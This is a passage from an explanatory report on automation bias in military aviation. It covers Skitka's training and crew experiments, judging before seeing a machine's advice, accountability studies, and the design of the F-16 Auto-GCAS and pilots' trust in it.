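Verbal warnings have some use. In a second experiment for NASA, Skitka had 144 students perform simulated flight tasks, with 48 working alone and the rest in pairs. The automated monitor again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions, but this time the students received one of three kinds of training.

| Training | Wrong instructions followed (of 6) | Wrong instructions resisted |
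|---|---|---|
| They could check the monitor | 3.84 | 36% |
| They must check the monitor | 3.31 | 45% |
| They must check it, and why people fail to | 2.59 | 57% |

The third group learned about automation bias by name, including its two kinds of error and how to avoid them. They followed about a third fewer wrong instructions than the first group, but the training had no effect on omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six across the experiment.

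Skitka reports that the third group also did significantly better than the second. Her figures make this doubtful, because if the groups were the same size, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in seven. Explaining the bias clearly worked better than a mild reminder that checking was possible, but it may not have added much to a firm order to check.

According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. They may not eliminate it, since even the best-trained students followed more than two in six wrong instructions, but reducing that number by a third would still be useful to an air force.

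Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the monitor, right or wrong, and it made no difference. The word gave no clue about which instructions needed checking, and people soon stop noticing a prompt that is nearly always unnecessary.

Tesla tried something similar on a large scale in December 2023, when it recalled two million cars and updated their software with more prominent alerts to keep drivers attentive. Kahn and colleagues consider the effect unclear. They note that users could ignore the instructions, and that the American road-safety regulator opened a new investigation four months later.

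The result for pairs is the most troubling for military crews, because a second person is the traditional safeguard. The students resisted about 46 percent of the wrong instructions overall. If two people checked independently at that rate, at least one of them would catch:

1 − (1 − 0.46)² ≈ 71%

In Skitka's study, pairs did no better than people working alone. One reason may be that the co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to work through, and only the pilot pressed the buttons. Another possible reason is that people often make less effort when they share a task. Skitka cites earlier research in which people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as alone. A parallel study with professional pilots also found automation bias in two-person crews, but it didn't test pilots working alone for comparison.

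A second person may still help, but this evidence suggests that two people looking at the same display with the same expectations provide closer to one independent check than two. The captain of USS Vincennes needed someone assigned specifically to reread the airliner's altitude. The formula above would be more realistic if the second person used a different source and reported before hearing the first person's conclusion. In a single-seat fighter, the nearest equivalent to a second person is a controller or a wingman with his own sensors.

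### Judging before seeing the advice

A person who commits to an answer first can't use the machine's answer as a starting point. Disagreement then becomes a useful signal. Suppose a machine labels aircraft correctly 95 percent of the time, a person does so 80 percent of the time, there are only two possible labels, and their errors are independent. In 100 cases:

| | Cases |
|---|---|
| Both right | 76 |
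| Machine right, person wrong | 19 |
| Machine wrong, person right | 4 |
| Both wrong | 1 |

The person and the machine disagree in 23 of the 100 cases, including four of the machine's five errors. If a quick judgement takes 10 seconds and a full check takes 60, judging every case and fully checking only the disagreements takes about 40 minutes, compared with 100 minutes for fully checking every case. This method helps less if the person and the machine often make the same mistakes, for example because both treat a missing IFF reply as hostile.

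Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this approach in 2021 with 199 people, who had to reduce the carbohydrates in meals with advice from an AI. Some had to decide before they saw the advice, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. Taken together, these designs made people rely less on wrong advice than when they were simply shown the advice and an explanation. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped them most. In the convoy and uncertainty-display experiments too, people's opinion of a display was a poor guide to how well it worked.

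Having people answer before they see the machine's recommendation suits a targeting staff with hours to work much better than a pilot under attack. In a fighter, the label usually appears along with the track. Designers could delay the label for a few seconds, but the pilot would lose those seconds on every aircraft, including the hostile ones. The evidence from food choices doesn't involve four-second decisions. The surveys with aircraft pictures did have a time limit, but everyone in them answered first, so they can't show whether answering first helped.

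### Holding people accountable

Militaries already hold people accountable for their decisions, and some evidence suggests that accountability makes people more careful. In an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000, students who knew they would have to justify their overall performance or their accuracy made fewer omission and commission errors than other students.

Accountability had a less clear effect on professionals. In an experiment by Mosier and colleagues, making airline pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors.

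The researchers' instruction may have added nothing because the pilots already felt as accountable as they were going to. Or careful pilots may both check more and describe themselves as accountable, in which case trying to make a careless pilot feel accountable would do little. Either way, the evidence gives a commander no reason to expect that a signature on an approval form will improve detection. What the commander holds people accountable for probably matters more, since someone who is accountable for the number of targets processed has a reason to skip checks.

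### Automatic ground avoidance

With all of these remedies, a person still decides whether to accept the machine's output. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, removes that step. When an F-16 is about to hit the ground, the computer rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 G and then returns control to the pilot. Earlier systems only warned pilots, who learned to doubt the warnings because of false alarms.

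According to Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, the system's designers ranked three principles in order of priority. The system must do no harm, it must not get in the pilot's way, and it must avoid a collision. Avoiding collisions comes last because pilots can switch the system off. If an earlier trigger could prevent 99.5 percent of crashes but annoyed pilots so much that they turned the system off for a tenth of their flying, it would prevent only about 90 percent. The designers aimed for 98 percent with a trigger that pilots would leave on.

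To find that trigger, they had test pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they reached their own limit of comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. From these flights came a rule that the system would wait until 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a pull-up could still clear the ground. In simplified form:

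height at which it acts = height needed to pull out + rate of descent × 1.5 seconds

An aircraft diving at 60 degrees and 250 metres per second, with its wings level, loses about 217 metres of height each second and needs about 750 metres to pull up at a steady 5 G. The system would act at roughly 1,075 metres. A pilot who was awake and paying attention would normally have pulled up by then, so he would rarely notice the system.

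Koltai, Ho and colleagues, in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, interviewed the same 15 test pilots as Lyons and colleagues and found a good deal of initial distrust. Some people in the Air Force believed that flying into the ground "weeds out the weak", so a good pilot wouldn't need help. Several pilots thought the system would be valuable for their colleagues but not for themselves. The crash of an aircraft without the system also prompted gossip that the system didn't work.

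Eleven of the pilots marked on a graph how much they trusted Auto-GCAS and how capable they thought it was, at the beginning and end of their experience with it. They tended to start with too little trust, the attitude behind algorithm aversion, but after flying with the system they finished only slightly below the ideal line, where trust matches capability. The pilots said that Auto-GCAS never took over sooner than they would have acted themselves, and that it used the manoeuvre they had learned in training. Most were comfortable with level seven on a ten-level scale of automation, at which the machine does the whole job and tells the pilot afterwards.

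Many of these pilots had helped to develop or test the system, and they knew and respected its engineers. Koltai and colleagues warn that this may have made them too positive. The graph also compares each pilot's trust with what that pilot believed the system could do, so a pilot who overestimated the system could still fall on the ideal line.

The operational record of the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System is better evidence. The Air Force began fitting the system to its F-16s in 2014. In May 2016, it pulled an F-16 out of a dive over Arizona after a student pilot passed out in a hard turn. By the early 2020s, officials credited it with saving at least ten pilots and nearly as many aircraft. Counting an incident as a save means judging that the pilot wouldn't have recovered alone, which is harder when he was conscious but slow to react than when he had passed out.

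Pilots can still become complacent with the system. Three of the 15 test pilots said it would change how they flew, and one had found himself more comfortable flying lower. Pilots disagreed about two arrowheads on the head-up display, which move toward each other as the aircraft nears the point where the system will act. The arrowheads let a pilot pull up before the system does, but he can also use them to see how close to the ground he can get. Developmental test pilots generally wanted them off by default, while operational test pilots wanted them on.

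If the system prevents 98 percent of crashes, pilots would have to get into 50 times as many otherwise fatal dives to cancel the benefit. But the 98 percent refers to past accidents, and a pilot who deliberately uses the system as a low-flying aid may get into situations those accidents didn't include.

Ground avoidance is unusually easy to hand over to a machine because terrain doesn't move or resemble anything else, the same manoeuvre is almost always right, and an unnecessary climb usually delays the pilot by only a few seconds. Designers of other systems could also find out when skilled people would act and make the machine wait until just after that point. This would be much harder with a Patriot battery in automatic mode, which must identify an aircraft before responding and can kill a friendly crew if it fires in error.
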